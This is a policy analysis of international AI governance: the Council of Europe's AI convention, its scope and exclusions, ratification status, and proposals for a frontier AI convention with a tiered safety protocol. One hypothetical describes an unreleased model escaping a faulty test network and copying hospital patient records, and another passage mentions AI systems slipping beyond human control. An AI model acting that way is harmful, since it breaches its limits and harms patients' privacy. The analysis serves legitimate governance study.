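If the BWC had contained a clause like Article 31, keeping the treaty closed until its drafters agreed on verification, there would probably have been no ban for decades, and perhaps not even now. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory in 1972, and the United States could accept a treaty without them partly because it had already renounced its own biological weapons.

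The drawback of leaving verification for later was that its opponents could block it without losing the treaty's benefits. When the United States rejected the verification protocol in 2001, it remained a full member of the BWC, and the ban on other countries' weapons still protected it.

Article 31 forces a choice of that kind, and it makes everyone wait for the whole package. The agreement would also set up a supply network and a financing mechanism, but neither can start until states settle their dispute over contracts. A government that is content with how laboratories share pathogens and companies sell vaccines today can easily wait, so the clause puts pressure mainly on those that want the agreement most.

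Eighteen months is too short to judge the clause. The parties have missed one deadline, but they are still negotiating the text, whereas the BWC's members are not negotiating one on verification. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the Pandemic Agreement will still need to be ratified. WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force, so early 2029 is a reasonable guess for when the Pandemic Agreement will enter into force.

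Keeping a frontier AI treaty closed for signature until frontier AI is defined would prevent governments from taking credit for joining an empty treaty. It would also help any country that wanted no treaty, since its diplomats could support the principles while delaying the treaty with repeated objections to the definition. The countries that host the leading developers are best placed to do this, because they have the technical expertise and the least to gain from new limits.

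The narrower safeguard in Article 12 may be the better one to copy. An AI convention could open for signature at once and create its institutions, but delay certain duties until others were ready. For example, countries might have to admit inspectors to their data centres only once the annex also guaranteed other members access to safety research or computing power. Neither side could then get what it wanted while delaying what it had to give in return. If they never agreed, both duties would stay suspended, and the convention would be in force but incomplete, like the BWC.

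## How the Council of Europe's AI convention defines AI, and whether protocols can complete it

Governments have already written one framework convention on AI, the Council of Europe's "Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights ...". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. Its short definition of AI covers everything from a spam filter to the most capable model, and none of its articles mentions frontier AI. As of December 2026, the convention is not in force, and its committee has no protocol in its work plan.

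### Who wrote it and what it requires

In December 2021 a preparatory committee adopted a paper on what a legal framework for AI might contain. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, then told a second committee to negotiate a convention. Eleven non-member states joined the talks: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay). The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the eleven was from Africa, or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. China, which hosts many of the leading developers outside the United States, had no part in writing the text.

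The Council of Europe's convention (2024) aims to keep everything people do with AI systems, from design to retirement, "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Each party must have measures to protect privacy, equality and human dignity, and to stop people from using AI to undermine elections or courts. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain and to get enough information to contest the decision. Governments should try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, such as a chatbot on a public website. Each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

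Most of these duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the word "maintain" makes them much easier to meet because existing measures can count. If a country's equality law already bans discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or an algorithm rejects the candidate, the government can offer that law as its measure on equality. The Council of Europe (2024) also issued a report explaining what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights, and they accepted that a party's measures could include guidance with no legal force.

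### One definition for spam filters and frontier models

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence a physical or virtual environment. These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit.

The drafters took this wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that had adopted it on 8 November 2023. They wanted countries to use the same terms in different agreements, and a definition abstract enough to still apply as the technology changes.

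Much depends on the word "infers". According to the explanatory report, the definition is meant to separate AI from simpler software that only follows rules written by people. If a programmer tells a filter to delete every email containing the word "lottery", the filter is not an AI system. If the filter has learned from a million old emails which ones are likely to be junk, it is one, and it then meets the same test as a frontier model:

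| Part of the definition | Spam filter that learned from examples | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep junk out of the inbox | Carry out whatever task the user sets |
| Input | An email | A question, a document or a company's entire code |
| Output | A decision to move the email to the junk folder | Text, software or a long series of actions |
| What the output can influence | One person's inbox | Computer networks, laboratories, markets |

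Article 2 adds that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment, but none of the convention's duties depends on either.

The explanatory report lets each party specify the definition further in its own law, "without limiting its scope". A country could therefore list the techniques that count as inference. It could also create a special class for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and give their developers extra duties, since another article allows parties to go further than the convention requires. But it could not redefine "artificial intelligence system" to mean only those models, because that would exclude spam filters.

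The convention lets each party define frontier AI but does not require it to, and does not require the parties' definitions to match. Article 2 is a scope definition, like the climate convention's description of greenhouse gases, and will probably last as well as that one has. The climate negotiators later added a list of gases for the duties that needed one. The AI convention has no equivalent list and does not need one, because its duties are general enough to apply to any AI system.

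### Managing risk without a list of models

The convention covers only activities with "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An ordinary spam filter rarely has that potential, but one that discards appeals sent to a court might deny people access to justice. The court's filter raises more concerns under the convention than a frontier model used to write birthday poems, even though the frontier model is far more capable.

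This approach makes it hard for a developer to argue that a new kind of frontier model is outside the treaty, and it sets no threshold that could go out of date. The focus on rights can also cover the dangers that governments worry about most. For example, a model that can help attackers shut down hospitals threatens patients' right to life, and a government could act on that basis. But the convention gives officials no way to tell which models they should examine before people start using them. Its exceptions for national security, defence and unreleased research systems make this harder.

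The main tool is Article 16, which requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. The measures must be "graduated and differentiated", so they are stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. They must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and written records. They should also require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate".

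Article 16 requires governments to take account of a system's "context and intended use", which is a weak guide to what a general-purpose model can do. An assessment of a coding assistant that considered only its intended use could miss the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Governments must also consider the severity and probability of potential impacts, so a careful regulator could reasonably conclude that it must test for misuse. But if a regulator just accepted the company's description of its product, it would be hard to show that this broke the treaty.

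The drafters wanted a uniform approach to assessing risk, but also thought that each country was best placed to choose its own rules. These aims conflict when countries regulate the same model. One party might require outside auditors to test it before release, while another lets the developer test it and keep the results private, and both could plausibly claim to comply. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a tonne of CFC-11 counted the same in every country.

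Article 16 also requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides which uses those are and whether to ban them or take a milder measure. A government could therefore assess live facial recognition in public places, choose a licensing scheme and still comply. The explanatory report recommends bans only for unacceptable risks, and suggests reviewing each ban so that governments can lift it once the risk has fallen.

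The clause also covers only *uses* of AI, so it doesn't require anyone to consider whether a developer should stop training a particular model, which is what some proposals for frontier AI are about. The parties to the climate convention eventually agreed on how much warming is too much, but the AI convention permanently lets each government decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

### What twenty jurisdictions have done so far

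Because the convention leaves so much to national law, its value for frontier AI depends on what governments require at home. Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 survey details these requirements for twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but no country that hosts a frontier developer. The researchers read the legal texts provision by provision because a list of laws does not show who has to do what.

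The paper covers four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, setting prohibitions and detecting breaches of them, and reporting serious incidents. It records a confirmed absence of provisions in a jurisdiction as a result, so that readers can tell a gap in the law from a gap in the research.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had them in all four. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and only five jurisdictions had more than one provision in every area. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Many had set up bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on their findings. The prohibitions dealt with how people use a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do, so regulators would mostly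 have to wait for harm before enforcing them.

Joining the convention would not fill these gaps. None of its articles refers to general-purpose models, so a country that joins takes on no duties specific to them. The EU does have such duties, but they come from its AI Act, which it adopted before the convention opened for signature. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would carry out its obligations concerning private companies mainly through that Act.

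The survey can't show what difference the convention will make, because the treaty was not yet binding on anyone when the researchers collected their data. Once it is in force, regular reports to the other parties might embarrass some governments into turning guidance into law. Schwab and colleagues also argue that countries can close gaps through national law before governments agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Enforcement would still be difficult, since these countries would have to apply their rules to companies based elsewhere.

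### One ratification in two years

The convention is still a long way from binding anyone. In its first year, according to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, 16 countries and the EU signed it. Four more countries signed in the second year, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, gave these totals on 23 October 2026:

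| Signatories | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | 0 |
| Other countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. None of the EU's member countries has signed separately. The three will most likely come from the fifteen members in the table, though any other member state could still sign and ratify.

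Moldova, Canada and Israel said in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). If all three ratified, the convention would have four ratifications but only one from a member state, so it would still need two more member states. Switzerland may become one of them. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) announced a conference in Zurich that September on topics including how Switzerland might ratify.

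The convention did not enter into force on 1 November 2025, as some websites report. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives this date in an August 2025 update and lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. But Britain and Norway have only signed, France has neither signed nor ratified, and the Council of Europe describes the EU as the treaty's "first Party". At the April meeting, five months after the reported date, one of the Council's directors general was still urging everyone to work towards entry into force.

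The treaty's timetable also rules out entry into force by December 2026. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts when the last required ratification arrives. Even if every missing ratification had arrived on 24 October, the day after the date of the Dutch record, the wait would have lasted until 24 January and the treaty would have entered into force on 1 February 2027.

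### Whether protocols could complete it

The negotiators' original instructions were much like the ozone design. They allowed for a general binding treaty together with "additional binding or non-binding instruments" on AI in specific sectors, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. An early draft from the Council of Europe repeated this in its preamble. The final preamble refers to the treaty's "framework character" and mentions only "further instruments to address specific issues". That still leaves room for protocols, but the original plan divided the subject by sector, and a frontier model is not specific to any one sector.

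The rest of the AI convention does little to bring protocols about. It has no article on protocols and no annexes, whereas the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer came with annexes and gave its conference of the parties the power to adopt protocols. The AI convention's conference of the parties can discuss "possible supplementation", propose amendments and make non-binding recommendations. The conference has no fixed schedule of meetings, although the parties are supposed to consult periodically.

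The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention and would presumably have to adopt any protocol to it. Only Council of Europe members can vote there, so the United States, Canada and Japan could help write a protocol on frontier AI but could not vote on the final text. They could still choose not to ratify it.

Amending the convention is even less promising. The Committee of Ministers has to approve an amendment, and every party then has to accept it. If the treaty had twenty parties and nineteen accepted a new article defining frontier AI, the amendment would bind none of them. According to the explanatory report, governments are expected to use this procedure for minor technical changes and to make major ones through "amending protocols". By contrast, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can change their limits by a two-thirds vote, and even a change to the Kyoto Protocol's list of gases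 needed acceptance by only three-quarters of its parties.

The conference must also adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. The climate convention had a similar requirement, and its parties have never agreed on how to vote. The same deadlock would do less damage here because this conference has so little power.

Like the ozone convention, the AI convention has aims, general duties and a conference of the parties, but it lacks the ozone convention's mechanism for adding detail. It seems closer to the other type of framework convention, in which each country supplies the detail in its own legislation. The Council of Europe has used the label that way before, for its Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, in force since 1998. The explanatory report's list of human rights treaties mentions "its Protocols" alongside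 many of the organisation's other conventions, but not alongside the one on minorities.

The label "framework" is a weak guide to whether protocols will follow. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention is not called a framework, yet states later added protocols to it, including one in 2018 that modernised the whole treaty. The organisation can therefore update an old technology treaty, but this overhaul came 37 years after the original.

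For now, the Council of Europe is providing the detail through guidance. Its HUDERIA method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law is not legally binding. A new committee on digital technologies took over the work in 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) lists eleven items it must produce by the end of 2027. Five are further parts of HUDERIA, the others include studies, an online platform and a report on long-term strategy, and none is a protocol. In October, according to the Council of Europe, the committee adopted two of the HUDERIA parts, one on consulting the people a system affects and one on who is responsible for what in an AI project.

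Guidance suits a subject that changes this fast because a committee can revise it without waiting for parliaments. Governments that have not joined the convention can also use it. At the April meeting, South Korea and Egypt spoke of aligning their national approaches with models such as HUDERIA. But users of HUDERIA choose which systems to assess, and the method does not oblige them to assess frontier models.

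A protocol could still emerge from this work. The committee may propose new legal standards, and its study of AI trends, due by June 2027, might identify a subject for one. But a protocol on frontier AI would face two problems that better drafting could not solve. The convention covers only the Council of Europe's field of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. Countries that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite them.

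Governments could start negotiating a protocol before the convention enters into force, as the ozone negotiators did. The Committee of Ministers could order talks on frontier AI and set a target year at any time. Leaving it to the conference of the parties would take longer. Even if the last ratification needed had arrived on 5 December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027, and the conference would have until the spring of 2028 just to agree on its rules of procedure.

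## What the Council of Europe convention excludes: national security, defence and research

A frontier model easily meets the definition of AI in the Council of Europe's convention, but much of what people do with one could fall outside the treaty. Article 3 sets the scope, and negotiators argued over it more than any other article. It applies the convention fully to public authorities and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. It also lets parties exclude national security, and it excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems.

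### Article 3, clause by clause

Each party must apply the whole convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this covers every level of government and companies that work under a government contract or provide public services. If a city hires a firm to run software that decides who gets housing benefit, the party has the same duties as if the city ran the software itself.

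For all other activity by **private companies**, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it has to declare how. It can apply the convention's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or even voluntary. It can change its declaration at any time. Parties have to do something about the risks and report on it to one another, so *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) goes a little too far in describing the treaty as excluding private-sector uses of AI. But a government could plausibly comply with the treaty through a voluntary code of conduct.

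A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its **national security** interests. A government could still choose to apply it to its intelligence agencies. The exemption also covers private contractors, such as a firm that analyses intercepted messages for a spy agency. It comes "with the understanding that" the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The explanatory report adds that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. Ordinary police work stays under the convention unless national security is at stake.

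**National defence** gets a single sentence, which places "matters relating to national defence" outside the treaty. Parties therefore have no choice to make about whether to apply the convention to defence. The sentence does not mention lawful conduct, but according to the explanatory report, international law still covers military AI.

The convention does not cover **research** and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers test a system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once developers release a system, it should in principle comply with the convention, including in how they designed it. Even for excluded research, the convention calls on governments to enable supervised test environments and requires them to exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research.

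### How the exclusions got in

The first version was the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the negotiating committee's chair proposed that June. The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* followed in July 2023, and in December the Council published another draft full of competing options.

| Text | Private companies | National security | Defence | Research before release |
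|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Same scope as public bodies | A ground for restricting some individual rights | Outside | Inside |
| July 2023 | Same scope as public bodies | A ground for restricting the treaty's principles | A ground for restricting the treaty's principles | Outside, unless tests or other uses could affect rights |
| December 2023 | Three options | Four options | Outside | Several options |
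| Final, 2024 | Each party chooses how to address risks | Each party may leave it out | Outside | Outside, unless testing could affect rights |

Hoxtell interviewed seven people about the talks, most of them participants, and found that the European Commission and the United States dominated. American negotiators insisted from the start that they could accept binding rules only on governments' use of AI, not companies'. Congress had passed no general law on companies' AI, and the Biden administration's executive order mostly bound federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position. The State Department later described the treaty as a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments", without mentioning companies (quoted in Rotenberg (2025), *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

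The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let reluctant countries opt out. The Americans largely got their way, but the Commission won a requirement that each party declare what it will do about companies.

The EU and the United States reversed positions on national security. EU governments had just argued in the AI Act talks that security was a matter for each member state, and they never gave the Commission a mandate to include it in the convention. American officials wanted it included, reasoning that a country that used AI for repression could otherwise join the treaty and call its surveillance a security matter. They gave way once it was clear that the EU and others would not change their position. This account of the American position rests on anonymous interviews, including one with a civil society representative, so the motives may have been more complicated.

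The final wording on security is weaker than most of the December 2023 options. Three of the four would have exempted or restricted security activities only "if" governments conducted them in line with international law. Under that wording, a surveillance programme that violated human rights law would have lost its exemption, and the treaty's rules on complaints and oversight would have applied to it. The final text instead uses "with the understanding that", which leaves room to argue that the exemption survives even when the conduct is unlawful. Negotiators also dropped the word "essential", which came before "national security interests" in three of the options. Hoxtell counts the reference to international law as a victory for civil society, but it was a modest one at best, because all four December options already contained such a reference.

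The research exclusion was less contentious. Civil society groups wanted duties to begin at the design stage, so that nobody could build a harmful system without scrutiny. Government officials feared that this would stifle innovation and argued that the risks arise when people use a system.

A drafting group closed to civil society produced the last compromises. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, complained that these compromises reached the full committee too late for meaningful debate. She had represented the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, at the full committee's meetings but could not attend the drafting group's.

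### The objections and the defence

Critics of the security clause still wanted governments to consider national security. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), from the Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations, explains that the European Convention on Human Rights already allows governments to restrict rights for this purpose. A government that reads someone's messages can cite national security, but it must show that the measure was lawful, necessary and proportionate. CINGO wanted the AI treaty either to use the same test or to leave security out of the text, so that courts could weigh it case by case.

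CINGO also warned that countries outside the Council of Europe are not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The five non-European signatories of the AI convention have all joined the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on similar grounds. That reduces this concern, but people in those countries still cannot take their own government to the European Court of Human Rights.

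AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (March 2024) urged negotiators to support a stronger treaty and said nothing justified unconditionally waiving the usual safeguards for security and defence. The Council of Europe's own human rights commissioner wanted any exemption to be necessary and proportionate. The EU's data protection supervisor objected to limiting the treaty to public authorities, and Amnesty International also opposed the research exclusion.

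On 18 April the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted an opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which followed Ævarsdóttir's report. The report proposed deleting the defence clause and letting parties restrict the convention only where activities were "necessary" to protect security or defence. Ævarsdóttir also noticed that parties must tell one another what they do about private companies but not what they exclude on security grounds, so outsiders may never learn how widely governments use the exemption. A month later, the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention with both the security and defence clauses intact.

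The best legal argument for the defence clause is that the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the organisation's work. The drafters copied that phrase into the convention, and the European Commission (2025) cited the statute as the reason for the clause. Ævarsdóttir replied that human rights treaties still apply when military activities interfere with people's rights. That is true and would have justified a narrower clause, but an organisation has an obvious reason not to write rules on a subject its own statute excludes. The argument does not support the national security clause, because the statute's exclusion does not mention national security. The Council of Europe's 2018 protocol on data protection covers data processing for national security, with exceptions.

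The other argument for these clauses is that important states would not have signed without them. The evidence for this is good in the case of the clause on private companies, because American negotiators said so. But by October 2026 none of the four countries that wanted that concession had ratified the convention, and Hoxtell thought American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The EU, which received the concession on security, has ratified.

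The final treaty allows no reservations except one about the division of powers in federal states. Its other exceptions are in the text itself, where every party can use them. Campaigners had suggested letting each reluctant country make its own exception instead. In a letter to the US secretary of state, they argued that the United States should not ask every other country to give up safeguards.

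ECNL, which represented CINGO in the talks, compared the treaty to an "(empty) eggshell" in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024). That is an unfair description of the rules on public authorities, which cover courts, benefit offices and most police work. It is more accurate for frontier AI, because private companies develop most of it and governments increasingly treat it as a security matter.

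### What the EU and Ukraine chose

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warned that the treaty's lack of clarity would harm legal certainty, especially given the private sector's role in AI. The EU and Ukraine have since made declarations on private companies, and the Dutch government's record of the convention reproduces them in full.

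The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles and duties to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It will do so only through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, according to its decision on the convention, reproduced by EU Monitor. Companies in the EU should therefore face few new rules, if any.

Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures". Under the treaty, each party is supposed to specify how it intends to meet the obligation, but Ukraine's declaration names no measures and mostly repeats the treaty's wording.

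Suppose a company's AI system rejects a job applicant. The applicant's position could differ between Poland and Ukraine even if both governments comply with the same article of the treaty. In Poland, the EU's declaration means that the treaty's principles apply to the company, and the applicant can look for the details in the AI Act and other EU law. In Ukraine, if it ratifies without changing its declaration, the applicant would first have to find out which measures the government meant.

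### One model for banks, spies and armies

Article 3 sorts activities by who carries them out and why. That is awkward for a general-purpose model, which can serve almost anyone. Suppose a company trains one model and sells access to all of these customers:

| Customer and use | Position under Article 3 |
|---|---|
| A tax office choosing returns to audit | The full convention applies |
| A detective investigating a robbery | The full convention applies |
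| A bank assessing loan applications | The party chooses how to address the risks |
| An intelligence agency looking for foreign spies | The party may leave it out, but the agency must act lawfully |
| An army planning an attack | Outside the convention |

According to the explanatory report, the convention covers a "dual use" system (one with both security and other uses) insofar as it is intended for the other uses. This works well enough when a city uses a camera network to manage traffic and an intelligence agency uses the same network to follow suspects, since the convention covers the city's use even though it may not cover the agency's.

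A frontier model's different uses share the training that creates much of the risk, so if the model can find software flaws, both the bank and the army get that ability. The convention still applies to civilian uses, so a government could require tests of that ability before the bank gets access. But if an intelligence agency had already run such tests, it could probably treat them as related to national security. The convention would then not oblige it to share the results with the banking regulator.

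The exemption may also become easier to use as models become more dangerous, because officials can most easily call a capability a security matter if it could help people attack computer networks or build weapons. Article 3 does not specify who decides whether national security is at stake, so each government will presumably decide for itself, at least at first.

The defence clause has a similar problem. The December 2023 draft excluded activities involving AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence", which tied the exclusion to how people use a system. The final phrase, "matters relating to national defence", is looser, and a government might argue that it covers a developer's work on a civilian model that the army also depends on. The explanatory report's approach to dual use supports a narrower reading, but that passage is about national security, not defence.

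### When a test goes wrong

The research clause could apply to work like the AI-designed viruses that Brazil's ambassador raised at the biological weapons talks in August 2026, if the laboratory used an unreleased AI system that it was still developing. Designing a virus on a computer does not hurt anyone, but making and testing one could put lives at risk. A government could therefore reasonably decide that the clause's exception for testing applied and that the convention covered the work.

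Accidents are harder to deal with. Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model can break into computers by giving it a simulated network that seems to be sealed off from the internet. The seal is faulty, and the model gets into a hospital's real servers and copies patients' records. The test clearly had the potential to interfere with the patients' right to privacy, and arguably had it from the start, because the fault was there before the model found it. But the developer thought the test was safe, and a regulator would have had no reason to look at it.

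The clause is circular here. Somebody has to assess a test's risks to know whether the convention covers the test, but the duty to have them assessed comes from the convention.

Even if the convention covered the test, the government's duty would depend on its declaration, because the developer would be a private company. The EU's declaration mentions companies that market, make available or use AI systems. A company testing its own model is arguably using it, but the declaration does not mention development or testing. If a public body ran the test, the full convention would apply unless the government claimed the security exemption.

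The theft of an unreleased model would be even harder to bring under the treaty. If the developer had stored the model carelessly, the thief could do as much damage with it as any customer. But careless storage is hardly "testing or similar activities", so the exclusion would probably still apply.

It is also unclear when a model becomes "available for use". A developer may let its own engineers work with a model for months before selling it. The explanatory report pairs "making the systems available for use" with "supply" in a list of the stages of an AI system's life, which suggests the drafters had outside users in mind. On that reading, a powerful model could still count as research while a company used it internally, perhaps to help build the next one.

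The duty to exchange information may be the most useful part of the treaty after a failed test, because it explicitly includes risks that have arisen in research. A government that learned of the hospital break-in would have good reason to warn the other parties, even if it thought the test fell outside the convention. However, the phrase "as appropriate" gives it some discretion not to.

### Whether a protocol could bring these subjects back

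States can narrow a broad definition later without reopening the original treaty, as they did with greenhouse gases in the Kyoto Protocol. Adding a subject the treaty excluded is harder because governments have to accept something they previously refused.

The choice over private companies is the easiest to reverse, since a party only has to amend its declaration. Ævarsdóttir hoped that reporting and peer pressure would lead more governments to apply the full convention to companies. But a new government could also amend the declaration to weaken what its predecessor promised.

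The research exclusion partly stops applying when a developer releases a system. This helps address flaws that remain in the finished product, but it comes too late to prevent harm during testing. The conference of the parties could recommend a stricter reading of "made available for use" or "national security interests". Its recommendations are not binding, though the explanatory report states that parties are expected to take them into account in good faith.

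Changing the national security clause itself would require an amendment that every party accepts. A separate protocol on security looks easier, because the states that ratified it could accept duties among themselves without changing Article 3. They could model its wording on the 2018 data protection protocol.

But the EU's member countries insisted on leaving security out, and they hold 27 of the 46 seats on the Committee of Ministers, which would presumably have to adopt the protocol. The EU could not easily accept such duties on their behalf, because it treats national security as their responsibility. They would probably have to join the convention individually first, and none has signed it.

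Defence would be the hardest of the three exclusions to reverse, because the Council of Europe's statute would still exclude the subject even if every party agreed to delete the convention's defence clause. States would probably need a treaty negotiated elsewhere. The autonomous weapons talks could produce one, but they do not cover armies' use of frontier models to plan operations or sift intelligence.

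An exclusion does less harm if another treaty covers the subject, as the Montreal Protocol did for the CFCs that the climate convention left out. No AI treaty covers military or intelligence uses of frontier models. Negotiators of a new convention could include those uses without attaching duties to them at first, so that a later protocol would only have to add the duties. Some governments would probably resist even that, since other members could then ask about their intelligence agencies at every meeting.

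## Proposals for a framework convention on advanced AI

The Council of Europe's convention does little about the most capable models, and some researchers want a separate framework convention for them. Two detailed designs date from 2024. Researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sketched nine possible protocols, while Villalobos and Maas would put some specific duties into the convention itself.

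Both would start a new treaty rather than build on the existing one. Hoxtell sees the Council of Europe as a possible platform for standards with global reach, since countries outside it can join its conventions. Villalobos and Maas are more doubtful, because newcomers need the consent of every party and many countries had little say in the text. They point to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which Brazil did not join until 2022 and India had still not joined by 2024, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it.

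### Three aims and nine protocols

The Canadian design, which Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, describe as preliminary, has three aims. Each comes with examples of protocols that could follow:

| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits of AI | Access to AI tools and skills; AI for global public goods such as vaccines; sharing the income that AI generates |
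| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power over AI; AI persuasion and freedom of thought; military use |
| Include everyone in the big decisions | Legitimate decisions on future AI; worldwide discussion of human-level and sentient AI |

The convention would set out these aims and some principles, and establish a conference of the parties. It would leave most other institutions to the protocols so that states could agree on it quickly.

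Cass-Beggs and colleagues, however, would negotiate the public safety protocol first, because a catastrophe could kill millions of people and might be possible within a few years. They also think countries will find it easier to agree on avoiding disaster than on, say, redistributing income. A core group of countries could adopt this protocol before the others were ready, though it would eventually have to apply everywhere. The framework would mainly give countries more time to negotiate the other eight subjects.

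The safety protocol deals with two dangers. One is that people use AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen. The other is that they lose control of an AI system and cannot correct it or shut it down. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- **Negligible risk:** there are no common rules, and each country can regulate as it likes.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence that meets global standards. These might include safety tests by outsiders and protection against theft of the model.
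- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may build the system until safety methods improve.

### What the safety protocol would have to define

None of these tiers depends on whether a model is at the frontier. A frontier model could be in the lowest tier if evaluators were confident that it could not cause harm on a global scale, and an older model could move up a tier if someone found a dangerous use for it. The protocol would therefore need an agreed level of acceptable risk and a way to estimate the risk of each system, but not a definition of frontier AI.

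A council would set the acceptable level of risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking at other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core typically has to be below one in 10,000 a year. They do not propose that figure for AI, but the council would have to specify a limit of this kind. If each AI system were allowed a one in 10,000 chance a year of causing a global catastrophe, ten systems at that limit would create a combined risk of about one in 1,000 a year, assuming the risks were independent. The protocol would have to state whether the limit applied to each system or to all of them together.

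A scientific commission would have the harder task of estimating each system's risk. Nuclear engineers can work from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping human control. The commission would have to use tests of dangerous capabilities and rough proxies such as training compute and model size. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that these methods are at an early stage. They propose that when scientists disagree, regulators should act on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range.

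Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 a year, and three teams estimate the risk of a new model at one in a million, one in 50,000 and one in 5,000. The last estimate would put the model in a stricter tier unless the commission dismissed it as unreasonable. Governments would probably fight as hard over who sits on the commission as over the limit.

Under this plan, the council would set the tiers and the commission would keep reassessing which kinds of model belonged in them, so states would not have to negotiate another treaty each time the technical definition changed. This is a promising way to handle a definition that goes out of date quickly. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify how the council would vote, and a consensus rule would let any one government block a change.

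The joint laboratory seems the least realistic part. The United States and China would have to stop their own companies from building some of their most valuable products and leave that work to an international body. The proposal acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to persuade states to join institutions that limit their own technology. It also describes a slow scenario, in which safety methods improve and the laboratory has almost nothing to do, and a fast one, in which even the laboratory refrains from training the most powerful models. Governments would face the protocol's heaviest demands in the fast scenario, when they would have the most to gain from ignoring it.

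### Specific duties from the start

Villalobos and Maas present their design as a complement to the Canadian one, but they worry more about what happens if the protocols are never adopted. They therefore want a hybrid convention that sets detailed duties where most states already agree and includes some means of checking compliance from the start. If full verification proved politically impossible, the convention could at least begin with basic checks, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, and the conference of the parties could strengthen them without a protocol.

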